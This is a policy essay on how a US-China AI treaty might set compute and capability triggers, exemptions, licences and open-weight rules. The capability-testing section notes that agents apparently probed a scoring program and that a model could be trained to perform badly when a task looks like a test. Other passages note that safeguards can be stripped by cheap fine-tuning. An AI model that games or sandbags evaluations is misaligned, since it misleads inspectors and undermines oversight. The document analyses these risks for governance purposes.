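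Negotiators could lower the ceiling to compensate, but then it would reach much smaller companies. To keep a 10²⁶ FLOP ceiling at the same level of capability for three years, they would have to lower it to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP if methods improve three-fold a year, which would cover the 70-billion-parameter model. If methods improve six-fold a year, the ceiling would fall to 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP and cover even the 8-billion-parameter model. Covering such models would be deliberate, since by then they could do what a 10²⁶ FLOP model does today, but far more businesses can afford a training run of that size.

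A fixed threshold also covers more ordinary models over time, because companies keep buying more chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) cites an estimate that compute budgets for notable models have grown about 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a typical budget grows from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP in about twenty months. EU lawmakers chose a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 to single out a few exceptional models, but it may soon cover much of the industry. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the European Commission had not committed to one.

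How fast the ceiling becomes outdated depends on g, and researchers disagree widely about its value. The best-known estimate comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, which studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, or fell roughly three-fold a year, as summarised in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) also arrived at three-fold, according to Epoch AI. In 2025 Anthropic's Amodei guessed about four-fold, as quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives six-fold, and Ho now guesses ten-fold. The highest figures are in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which gives 16-fold or 60-fold depending on how the same data are averaged, and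 forecasts about 20-fold over the following year.

| Estimate | Central figure per year | Range | Factor after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024), in Epoch AI | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | 27 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, in Epoch AI | 3-fold | 2 to 40 | 27 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | 1 to 50 | 216 |
| Ho's current guess, in Epoch AI | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | 1,000 |
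| MIRI's expectation for the next year | 20-fold | 2 to 200 | 8,000 |

The estimates differ partly because they count different things. Ho's 2024 figure covers only pre-training, while MIRI's covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes the post-training that follows. MIRI also measures catch-up progress, using the model that has reached each level of capability with the least training compute so far. Followers can often reach a known level with little compute, especially by distillation. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97 percent of the original's capabilities with 3 percent of its training compute.

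The statistics are fragile too. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines many tests into one capability score C and relates it to training compute F by

C = k × log F + b

where k is the gain in capability from extra compute and b stands for the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same score falls by a factor of exp(Δb / k). With Δb = 0.297 and k = 0.168, that comes to about six. But the value of k comes from just three families of Meta's LLaMA models. One family alone implies four-fold progress, another five-fold and the newest twenty-fold, and the paper has no good explanation for the gap.

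Gundlach and colleagues raise a problem that matters more for a treaty. Past developers improved their methods and increased their compute at the same time, so a method that works well only at large scale looks like steady progress in methods. To separate the two, the team trained small transformers, the design behind today's language models, and small LSTMs, an older design. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, and Epoch AI puts it at about 6-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The other improvements the team tested together gave less than a ten-fold gain and hardly depended on scale. The team extrapolates that 88 percent of the gains it could account for, measured in logarithms, came from the move to transformers and a better balance between parameters and data, both of which depend on scale.

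If they are right, a ceiling on compute would also slow the progress that erodes it, because developers could no longer get the gains that require larger runs. Ho calculates from their results an improvement of about 2.2-fold a year at 10²³ FLOP, which would be about 11-fold over three years. He is cautious, however, because the conclusion extrapolates five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments, which stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP. He also thinks that much of recent progress comes from better training data, which a company could keep improving under a cap. He notes that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which fits his explanation better than theirs.

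Negotiators therefore can't safely write one rate of decline into a treaty. If they assume a three-fold annual decline and the true figure is six-fold, then after three years a training run at the cap will be as capable as they expected a run with eight times the compute to be.

### What happens after the main training run

A developer can improve a finished model without another large training run. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fine-tuning, a common form of post-training, typically uses less than 1 percent of the original training compute. California's law counts compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward a model's total. This rule works when one company does all the training, but it is harder to apply when someone else modifies a published model.

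Under EU rules, a company that modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For an ordinary model, those duties cover only the modification. If the original counts as a systemic risk, the company must meet all the duties for such models and notify the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. Most businesses can be sure of staying below the threshold, but so can someone with bad intentions. For a model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold is about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A fine-tuning run that used 1 percent of the original compute would take 5 × 10²² FLOP, about a thirtieth of the threshold, and could remove the model's safeguards or teach it to find weaknesses in software.

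Heavy inference is a bigger gap. A reasoning model works through many intermediate steps before it answers, and often does better when it runs for longer. None of the compute laws that *Beyond Training* (2026) surveys attaches any duty to inference. The paper lists extra inference, which needs no further training, as one of four ways to reach frontier capabilities while staying below a threshold. The others are fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models and expanding an already trained model.

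Developers can trade training compute for inference compute, and vice versa. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports a 2023 estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson that using ten to a hundred times more training compute reduces the inference compute needed by about a factor of ten. This suggests that a developer under a training cap could make up for some of the lost training compute by running its model ten times longer on each problem.

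*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes using a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute. This would be closer to a model's real abilities, but a developer could no longer be sure in advance that it complies, because it controls how much it trains a model but not how long customers run it. A pharmaceutical company that left a model working on a hard problem over a weekend could push a legal product over the limit.

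Running a model is also much harder to restrict than training one. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) points out that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of only a few can run it. If a model were dangerous merely when running, governments would have to monitor those small clusters, either by looking for forbidden work or by allowing only approved models on them. Barnett, who works at MIRI, concludes that it would be far easier never to train such a model. The strongest argument for a compute ceiling, despite its faults, is that it applies during training, while the work is still concentrated in a few large data centres. The difficulty of restricting models after training is also a reason to set the ceiling low, as the MIRI draft does.

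### Measured capability

A capability trigger would apply when a model can do something specific, such as guide an amateur through making a pathogen or break into a well-defended network. This is much closer to what the two governments fear, and it would leave a large but harmless model alone. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that an ideal agreement might permit a system's development based on a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough. The paper used training compute as a stand-in because the science of AI safety and testing was too immature.

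Testing still lags behind the models. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, most recent benchmarks, the standard sets of test problems, saturate within one to two years. The best models then get nearly everything right, and the test can no longer tell them apart. METR rates models by the length of the tasks they complete half the time, measured by how long those tasks take a skilled human. In May 2026, it said in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. A treaty banning models that can do a week's work alone would therefore have set a limit that METR's tasks could not reliably measure.

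Test results also depend on the wording of the questions, the software tools around the model and the amount of inference compute the tester uses. A company could pass an official test, then add better tools and sell a product that would have failed.

Models can also recognise tests. The Hugging Face agents evidently did, if METR is right that they were trying to find out how the scoring program worked. Those agents were aiming for a high score, but under a capability ceiling a developer would benefit from a low one, and could train a model to do badly whenever a task looks like a test. Even if the developer intends no deception, a model that behaves differently under test would give inspectors a misleading result.

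Some harmless work would be classed as dangerous, because the abilities that governments fear are often the ones that customers pay for. A security company needs a model that finds software flaws so it can repair them, but a criminal can use the same flaws to break in. Testing whether a model can find flaws does not distinguish between these uses. A narrower test could measure whether the model can carry out a complete attack without help, though the security company may want that ability too, to run practice attacks.

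A company would not know before training whether its model would pass the test. Developers can extrapolate from smaller models, but *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that a forecast from September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the next year's progress, probably because reasoning models arrived at that time. Investors would therefore risk funding a model that turns out to be illegal. The other government would face a worse risk, because a dangerous model would already exist by the time it was tested. Barnett notes that the parameters of the largest open models fit in about a terabyte. Files that small are easy to copy, and no one could prove to a rival that every copy had been deleted. Tests at intervals during training would reduce both risks, provided that the developer had to stop well short of the forbidden level.

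Governments might instead try to limit how quickly capabilities rise, which is closer to what Amodei asks for. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* shows that this would be hard to enforce. On simulated data, its method detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months under realistic conditions, but it also raised a false alarm in 38 percent of the simulations with no change in pace. On real data, it found that progress had sped up 1.95-fold in April 2024, just below the paper's two-fold threshold for an acceleration. A treaty that banned doubling the pace would have missed this speedup, the largest in recent years, and a false alarm might have halted the industry in a year when progress had not sped up.

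### Automated AI research

Negotiators could also restrict particular kinds of work, whatever the size of the model. The main candidate is automated AI research. Compute ceilings protect poorly against its risks, because AI systems running on existing chips could discover how to build dangerous models with less compute than the ceiling allows.

How dangerous it is for AI systems to do AI research depends on the returns to research, r. Doubling the total research effort multiplies efficiency by 2ʳ, so efficiency also doubles when r = 1. If r is above 1 and AI systems do the research, each round of improvement makes the next one faster, even without more chips. If r is below 1, progress gradually slows. Epoch AI reports that published estimates fall on both sides of 1.

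*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that those estimates may credit researchers with gains that came from larger training runs, because the estimates cover years when companies were rapidly adding compute. If so, a compute ceiling would already hold back much of the automated research, and a treaty would have less need for a separate rule about it. The paper also lists ways around the bottleneck, including predicting more accurately from small experiments and using approaches that need less compute. Ho expects compute to be a strong constraint but still sees about a 15 percent chance of a 100,000-fold improvement in a single year, which is high enough to justify looking for a rule.

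A rule separating dangerous development from ordinary business is hard to write because AI research overlaps with ordinary programming. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its software in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. That figure doesn't show how much automated research the company was doing, since a company's code can include billing systems and customer applications as well as training software.

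In September Anthropic published a narrower measure in a post about the pace of AI development. It reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. A treaty could in principle limit this share. But Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, and under a treaty each side would have an obvious reason to count leniently. The share also rose so fast that a limit of, say, 10 percent would have looked generous in February but banned the company's normal practice by August.

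OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, is another example of the overlap. OpenAI sells it to businesses, and its own staff can use it. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that the share of working days on which contributors to Codex's code merged very-high-effort work rose from about 2 percent in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8 percent a year later, and interprets the rise as a sign of help from AI. When an AI system improves Codex, it improves both a commercial product and a tool that speeds up AI research, so no inspector could classify that work as only one or the other.

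Making models cheaper to run raises the same problem. This is an ordinary commercial goal, since it cuts the cost of every answer a company sells. But *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* points out that gains in inference efficiency translate most directly into a larger automated research workforce. If engineers halve the compute that each copy of a model needs, the same data centre can run twice as many AI researchers. A ban on work that accelerates AI research would therefore cover much of what engineers at a cloud provider do.

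A broad rule against automating AI research would also restrict safety work, such as using AI agents to look for signs of deception in a model. If the rule were narrow, it would miss a university group or small company that discovers a better training method with an AI assistant anyone can buy. The chemical weapons treaty handles a similar overlap by judging chemicals by their intended use, but code at AI companies seldom has a single purpose.

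A more workable version could apply only to companies that train frontier models, and only to projects in which AI systems choose the experiments, run them and build on the results with little human direction. A bank's programmers would know they were outside it, but a frontier developer would be less sure which of its projects were covered, because AI systems can gradually go from assisting with a project to running it without anyone deciding that they should.

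### Use

Rules about use apply to what someone does with a finished system. Most companies find them the least burdensome, because they don't restrict training or research and a company usually knows what its product is for. The EU AI Act already takes this approach to sensitive uses. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, it will impose duties on AI in areas such as critical infrastructure, employment, education, law enforcement and border control from 2 December 2027. Lawmakers delayed these duties so that technical standards could be ready first. Even with a clear list of uses, companies needed those standards to know how to comply.

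The same European reform bans AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies to anyone who sells or uses a system for that purpose, and to anyone who sells one without reasonable safeguards against such use. A US-China treaty could adapt the safeguard rule by forbidding the sale of general-purpose models without reasonable safeguards against, for example, attacks on hospitals. Developers would comply by building the safeguards, but they could not be quite sure what "reasonable" means until regulators or courts had decided some cases.

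Rules on how AI may be used are suited to addressing misuse by third parties, and the understanding about human involvement in military decisions is one such rule. These rules do very little about loss of control, which can happen before a system is on sale, as in the Hugging Face attack. A developer could build a far more dangerous system for internal research without using it in a forbidden way. A criminal with a copy of an open-weight model would ignore the rules.

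### How the triggers could work together

Negotiators could apply a rule when a model meets any one of several conditions, or only when it meets all of them. The first approach catches more dangerous work but also more harmless work, while the second gives companies more freedom and more ways to avoid the rule. SB 1047 took the second approach, with a test that combined compute and cost. The EU AI Act is closer to the first, because the Commission can classify a model as a systemic risk for its capabilities even if its training used less than 10²⁵ FLOP. This power covers small, efficient models that a compute threshold would miss, but it leaves every developer below the threshold less certain about whether the rule will apply to them.

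The most promising combination uses training compute to decide which models must be tested, and the test results to decide what happens next. Suppose the two countries set the lower line at 10²⁴ FLOP. The company training the 8-billion-parameter model could confirm with a simple calculation that it was below the line and go ahead without asking anyone. The company training the 70-billion-parameter model would have to test for a few named dangers during training and again before release, and could continue as long as the results stayed well below the agreed limits. A ban would apply only above a much higher line, where nobody could predict what a training run would produce. A model above the lower line would have to be tested again after heavy post-training, no matter who did it.

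Under this arrangement, an outdated threshold also does less harm. If algorithms improve faster than expected, the governments can lower the threshold for testing, which would take a business some time and money, instead of the threshold for a ban, which could force it to drop the product. The arrangement still depends on tests that work, and a bad test would do more harm here than in a scheme with a low fixed ceiling, because the test would be the safeguard for larger models. Someone like Barnett, who thinks a single dangerous model may be impossible to contain, would not accept that risk.

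A deal could add rules about use for the narrow purposes that both governments want to forbid outright. Automated AI research is better suited to a reporting requirement for frontier developers than to a treaty ban. Each developer could disclose how much of its research AI systems lead, using a common method and outside raters. A sudden jump in that share would be a reason to test the company's models more closely. Because only frontier developers would have to report, a programmer at a bank would not need to ask whether fixing a bug counts as AI research.

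## Which exemptions could a deal contain, and would they weaken it?

Any limit low enough to stop dangerous training would also stop some work that neither government minds. For example, a drug company looking for new medicines might want to train a large model on protein sequences, laboratory records and scientific papers, with enough general reasoning ability to read a new paper, suggest an experiment and explain why the last one failed. If the model had 40 billion parameters and was trained on 10 trillion tokens, training would take about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than twice the MIRI ceiling.

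If a deal banned new general-purpose training above 10²⁴ FLOP, the company would need an exemption. Published proposals suggest six kinds of exemption. The figures in the first two sample rules come from the MIRI draft, and the other rules are illustrations.

| Exemption | Sample rule | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|
| Existing models | A company may keep selling any model it finished before the deal and train it further with up to 10²³ FLOP. | Today's AI companies and their customers |
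| Small models | Anyone may train a model with less than 10²² FLOP without asking. | Start-ups, universities, hobbyists |
| Specialised systems | A model may exceed the ceiling if it serves one field and shows no broad abilities outside it. | Drug companies, weather services, carmakers |
| Research | A laboratory may exceed the ceiling for scientific or safety work if it publishes the results. | Universities, safety researchers |
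| Licensed projects | A developer may exceed the ceiling in an inspected data centre once both governments approve its plan. | The largest AI developers |
| Compute allowance | Each country may use a fixed amount of training compute a year, which its companies may divide or trade. | Efficient developers and those with money for permits |

Exemptions would preserve some of the benefits of AI. They should also make a deal easier to get through a legislature, because a carmaker that can carry on as before has little reason to lobby against it. This political effect is plausible, but nobody has tested it with an AI treaty.

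There is more evidence for the claim that strict rules drive people to evade them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of export-controlled Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. It also cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69 percent of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. These cases show that people get round restrictions when they want AI badly enough, but not how many would have obeyed if offered a lawful alternative, which the argument for exemptions depends on.

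### Existing models

The drug company might get most of what it wants from the exemption for existing models. It could download a finished open-weight model with 100 billion parameters and train it further on biology. By the usual rule of thumb, 10²³ FLOP is enough for about 170 billion tokens, or 170 times as many as the law firm in the earlier example used. The resulting model should keep most of the original's reasoning ability and have far more knowledge of proteins. A model trained on biology from the start may still handle protein sequences better.

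Developers could stretch this exemption by repeatedly improving an old model. The MIRI draft caps the compute for each post-training run, so ten runs could together use as much as the largest new training run it allows. Negotiators could prevent this by capping the total compute for all further training on a model, though someone would have to track that total when the model changes hands.

Selling existing models also takes chips. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes requiring frontier companies to serve outside customers, rather than just permitting it. They would have to use at least a set share of their compute for this, for example 70 percent. They would keep earning money but have much less compute for building new models.

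A company could get around the requirement by having a customer generate training data and sell it back. The group would therefore ban frontier companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customer data. This would interfere with ordinary product development, because an AI supplier could no longer train its models on a drug company's failed queries, even if the drug company wanted it to.

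Another weakness of a percentage is that if a company buys ten times as many chips, the 30 percent left over grows tenfold too. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, instead recommends a hard cap on the total compute that companies put into internal research and development. Under a cap, a company could expand its business without expanding its research. The essay argues that this would do less harm than data-centre moratoriums or six-month pauses in training.

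### Small models

A safe harbour declares a class of activity lawful in advance if it meets stated conditions. If training below 10²² FLOP were exempt, the drug company could train a model with a billion parameters on 1.6 trillion tokens without official review. This model might be able to predict some properties of proteins, but it would probably be poor at general reasoning, and the company had planned to use about 240 times as much compute.

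In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues for capping the compute behind AI systems and making developers of advanced AI liable for more of the harm it does. He also proposes safe harbours from this stricter liability. Under the terms on its website, ordinary fault-based liability would still apply to systems that are weak, narrow or below a compute threshold. He would set that threshold at least ten times lower than the caps, so a developer who slightly miscounted its compute and crossed the threshold would face stricter liability but still be far below the caps.

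Developers could exploit a small-model exemption by dividing a large project into parts or by distilling a large model into a small one. Like any fixed threshold, it would also allow more capable models as methods improved.

Home computers raise a similar problem. Plan A, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, imagines the United States and China regulating AI jointly. The plan leaves consumer hardware alone because, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a dangerous project would need 5 to 10 percent of the world's computers, and no government could enlist that many in secret. If production of consumer hardware were on course to roughly double, the plan would consider tradable limits or chips redesigned so that they cannot train AI. Stating such a condition in advance is useful because manufacturers then know what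 would end their exemption.

### Specialised systems

The MIRI draft's exemption for applied research covers drug discovery only if the work does not advance "general cognitive capabilities". The drug company wants those capabilities, so its model would not qualify automatically. The company could ask for a special exception for medical technology, or it could cut the model to 16 billion parameters, which would bring training just under 10²⁴ FLOP. In that range, Scher and colleagues would let the treaty's technical body presume approval for medical work.

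Developers could also get around the deal by training a large model on proteins alone and connecting it to an existing general model that reads papers and plans experiments. Each model would be legal, but together they might do what the deal forbids in a single model. The technical body would have to decide whether the pair counts as one system.

Aguirre's idea of "Tool AI" shows why that is hard. The *Keep the Future Human* essay judges systems by how autonomous, general and capable they are. It treats systems with one of these features as the least problematic, says those with two need major efforts to manage, and would forbid those with all three at a high level. The drug company's model would be general and capable. If the company later let it run laboratory robots unsupervised, it would be autonomous too, even without further training.

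A developer could also call any general model a medical one after adding some medical data. Inspectors could test the model on unrelated work, such as programming, but the two governments would still have to agree on what the results mean. Friedman raises this objection to Plan A in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, arguing that both sides must trust the rules for classifying what the monitors find, however good the monitoring is. If a Chinese developer described a large model as a materials-science tool, American officials would have to accept or dispute that description.

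Specialisation also offers little protection against misuse. A model trained only on biology is unlikely to escape human control, but it could help someone design a pathogen. A deal that exempted specialised systems would therefore still have to restrict some of them, including some used in drug research.

### Academic and safety research

The EU AI Act exempts AI developed "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) points out that this does not clearly exclude commercial research. A company could move work into its research division, knowing that some of the datasets or models might later end up in its products. The paper bases this argument on the exemption's wording and does not count how many companies have done it. The problem is acute for drug companies, because most of their work before they have anything to sell is research.

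A stricter exemption could require publication. University scientists publish anyway, but the drug company would have to reveal results that its rivals could use. The company might therefore train the large model with a university on public data, publish that work, and then use its private data in a smaller post-training run. This would be legal under two exemptions and probably good for science, but it would also produce a general model above the ceiling.

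Safety research also overlaps with capabilities research, since understanding a model better often helps to improve it. The AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could separate the two, because companies know more than regulators and most projects do both. It would instead require frontier companies to devote perhaps 25 percent of their compute to safety research and publish the code and results. A company that used this compute to improve its products would fund the work alone but share the benefit with every competitor.

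Publication could also make safety experiments less relevant to the models people use, because companies might leave out their best production methods to avoid revealing them. The group would let some code stay private, starting at about 5 percent, which is low enough that little would go wrong if companies misused all of it. Its modelling assumes that the full 25 percent exemption would advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent spent openly on that purpose. Since the plan leaves only 5 percent for capabilities research, the exemption would then double the effective total. Only a trial could show whether the assumption is close.

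Even the group is wary of adding exemptions to its other rules. One of its options would bar companies from using models less than nine months old for AI research. The group would like to exempt testing, safety work and monitoring, but would drop those exemptions if companies could use them to evade the rule.

Under Plan A, all frontier companies would have to publish their algorithms and provide access to their models, according to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*. This would help universities and smaller companies use the best methods. It would also weaken the commercial incentive to invent new ones, which the AI Futures Project considers an advantage.

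### Licences for larger projects

A licence would let a few developers train above the ceiling under supervision. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation an IAEA for AI an NPT for AI*, suggests approval before training, reporting on data centre use, and checks before release. He also describes a joint project in which the United States and its allies would carry out frontier training. That project would not include China, so a US-China deal would need a shared version or matching licences in both countries.

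Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) proposes matching rules for both countries. Companies such as Anthropic and DeepSeek would train and sell models from monitored data centres, and the models would be available worldwide. Both governments would raise the limit on capability at the same time and rate. Of the arrangements considered here, this leaves the most room for new general-purpose products, but it depends on capability tests that have the weaknesses described earlier.

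The drug company could apply for its own licence or pay a licensed AI developer to train the model. Paying would be quicker if applications took years, but the company would have to share its data and some of its profits. A start-up with the same idea would have less bargaining power. A licensee could also use its licence more broadly than intended by building a model for medicine and then selling the model's general abilities to everyone else.

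Licences therefore tend to favour incumbents, who can pay for lawyers and inspectors and can wait for approval. This would add to an advantage they already have. Bornstein and Bedi (2026) argue in *AI Cap-and-Trade* that the cost of compute has already marginalised academics and smaller companies. Governments could respond by publishing the criteria for a licence and requiring licensed developers to serve customers on equal terms. These measures would protect the drug company as a customer but do less for a start-up that wants to compete with the developer.

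Governments could also favour companies for political reasons. MacCarthy describes a de facto licensing regime in the United States, where officials already use export controls to decide whether a model goes to the general public, to approved users or to nobody. The AI Futures Project thinks limits on compute are safer from this kind of favouritism because they apply equally to every frontier company. An official who judges each company's risk could more easily punish one the government dislikes.

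### A tradable allowance

The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) describes a scheme that relies less on officials choosing between projects. A regulator would cap the total compute for high-risk training runs, and developers would need permits for their share. Independent evaluators would set a multiplier for each developer based on its safeguards and the risk of misuse. The drug company would need permits for 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP if its multiplier were 0.5, or 4.8 × 10²⁴ if it were 2, perhaps because evaluators worried about pathogens.

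The company could buy these permits from an AI developer that valued them less, without having to persuade anyone that its model was narrow. *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A*, which answers his criticism that the plan is central planning, describes cap-and-trade as the "maximally libertarian" way to regulate. It acknowledges that limits on algorithmic progress are harder to organise this way.

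A total allowance does not limit the size of any one model. Suppose each country had an allowance of 10²⁶ FLOP a year. Its companies could train about forty models like the drug company's, or one company could buy all the permits and train a single model at a hundred times the ceiling. A deal would also need a limit on each run, and probably a limit on how many permits one company could hold.

The multipliers create another loophole because each government could score its own companies leniently and so raise its real total. The two countries could avoid this by setting the international allowance in unadjusted FLOP and using multipliers only to divide it domestically. Unfair scoring would then hurt domestic competitors but would not increase the country's share.

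Efficiency also conflicts with safety. Permits reward developers who get more from the same compute, which Bornstein and Bedi want in order to cut costs and energy use. But if the drug company learned to train its model with half the compute, someone could use the same method to build a more dangerous model under the cap.

### Permitted chips and breakout

Breakout is a rapid move from permitted activity to the prohibited capability. Exemptions make it faster because they leave chips, staff and working methods in place. Suppose a company lawfully uses 100,000 chips to serve customers, and each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second. If its government left the deal and ordered the company to train a model, those chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days.

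Without the data centre, the government would first have to build one. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites Epoch AI figures showing that the fastest frontier facility so far took about four months to build, and that the fastest planned gigawatt-scale one will take twelve. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might need a decade or more if governments had also dismantled the chip supply chain. Their estimate is less certain than the construction times because it is a guess about a world without AI chip factories.

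Permitted chips matter more here than hidden ones. The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten. If so, inspectors would know about roughly 65 chips for every one hidden in a secret site, and a government could seize those known chips.

The stock of chips would also grow while the deal lasted. If commercial demand raised the company's fleet from 100,000 chips to a million, the same training run would take three days. The AI Futures Project calls compute that a deal keeps away from capabilities research "dry tinder", because companies could put all of it into AI development when the deal ended. To counter this, Plan A includes "mutually assured compute destruction", which would put both sides' chips at risk. The MIRI draft would instead limit yearly chip production to replacements and modest growth. That would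 make a breakout take longer, but also limit how many customers companies could serve.

Scher and colleagues nonetheless decided against switching off all AI chips. They think governments can track and monitor chips well enough that the longer breakout time from a shutdown is not clearly worth losing every existing AI service. They also suggest joining chips with slow cables, because the training methods of 2025 need much faster connections than inference does. Replacing the cables would delay a violator and might alert inspectors. The protection would be weaker against reinforcement learning, because much of it is inference.

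Staff are harder to restrict than chips. The MIRI team estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. If they worked on permitted medical models, they would stay in practice and could return to general models quickly. A government could reply that it would rather know where they work than leave them unemployed and open to offers from a secret project. Both claims are conjecture about how people would behave, since no such deal exists yet.

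### Pressure to widen the exemptions

Companies would have good reason to ask for larger exemptions. Finke expects those with a stake in frontier AI to work hard to meet any condition for relaxing the limits, whatever its purpose. He adds that others might try to keep the limits in place even after AI became safe. Incumbents protected by licences would have an obvious motive to do this. The AI Futures Project expects companies to press assessors to rate their systems as safe. Neither source includes data on lobbying over AI limits.

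Negotiators could make lobbying harder by counting every exemption against one national compute total. If the drug industry then won more compute, carmakers and weather services would have less, so they would have a reason to object. The deal could also require both governments to approve any expansion of an exemption, as the MIRI draft does. Because the two countries are rivals, each would have a reason to refuse an expansion that only the other wanted. This check would fail if companies in both countries wanted the same exemption and the two governments traded approvals.

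### Open-weight models

Although a government can revoke a licence, lower an allowance or order a company to stop selling a model, it can't recall parameters that people have already downloaded. Open-weight release is therefore the hardest case for any deal, including one with generous exemptions elsewhere.

Safeguards offer weak protection once a model is public. Gomes, who opposes simple bans on release, reports that researchers undermined models' safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. The UK AI Security Institute found that a few dozen examples could remove safeguards within minutes. The safety objection therefore has experimental support, but how much harm would follow depends on what the model can do, which is much less certain.

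Suppose the drug company published its biology model so that universities everywhere could use it, and two years later someone found that it could seriously help people make a pathogen. The company could fix its own copy and warn its users, but the original version would remain on computers in countries that never signed the deal.

Gomes argues that restricting access can also harm safety. The ten-example attack also worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune, so a ban on publishing parameters would leave that weakness in place. But OpenAI can close a customer's account or withdraw the service, which no one can do with a downloaded copy. Gomes also expects users to move to unsupervised tools and foreign providers if they lose access to open models. The chip smuggling and the survey of employees support this only indirectly, since they concern other restrictions.

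The argument about competition has firmer support. MacCarthy reports that a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz estimated an 80 percent chance that a US start-up was using a Chinese open-weight model. Without such models, these companies would have to rent access from a few large developers on those developers' terms. MacCarthy suspects that some American officials might welcome a ban because it would protect those developers from Chinese competition, much as tariffs protect American carmakers from Chinese electric vehicles.

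Dependence is a greater worry outside the US and China. According to research that Gomes cites, only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of them offer the chips that AI needs. A hospital elsewhere can run a small open model on an ordinary server, but to use a closed one it must send its data abroad. MacCarthy adds that other countries will hesitate to rely on American models after seeing Washington use export controls to cut off access to some of them.

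*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a middle course in which developers could share more capable models under the right conditions and hold them back when there is a credible threat of misuse. MacCarthy's certificates, which hosting platforms would check, are one way to do this. But a certificate describes the model as the auditor tested it, and users can cheaply modify the model afterwards. Auditors should therefore remove the model's safeguards before testing it. They should also leave a wider safety margin than for a hosted model, because better tools will later get more capability out of the same parameters.

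Gomes proposes chips that report what they are running and limit the compute available to workloads that cannot be verified. These controls might eventually make it safer to publish capable models, but they would do little about the chips people already own. This is a serious gap because a small model can run on a home computer.

Under such rules, the drug company could keep the combined model on its own servers and let outside scientists use it there. It could publish a small protein model that had passed a test of whether it helps users work with pathogens. Scientists abroad would lose the freedom to adapt the combined model, and Chinese developers, who rely heavily on open release, would object to a general rule like this. If the restriction proved too cautious, the company could still publish the combined model later.

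## How did earlier treaties protect peaceful industry?

The treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and on the ozone layer, restricted dangerous technologies without shutting down the industries around them. The same uranium can be made into fuel for a power station or material for a bomb, and a chemical used in ballpoint-pen ink can be turned into mustard gas in one reaction. Chemical companies have operated under international inspection since 1997, but a plan to inspect biotechnology companies collapsed in 2001, partly because of concerns about trade secrets.

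### Nuclear power and "peaceful" explosions

The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep nuclear weapons because they had tested one before 1967. Every other member promises never to make or acquire one. In exchange, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" of all members to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). Members must also help one another with equipment, materials and scientific information.

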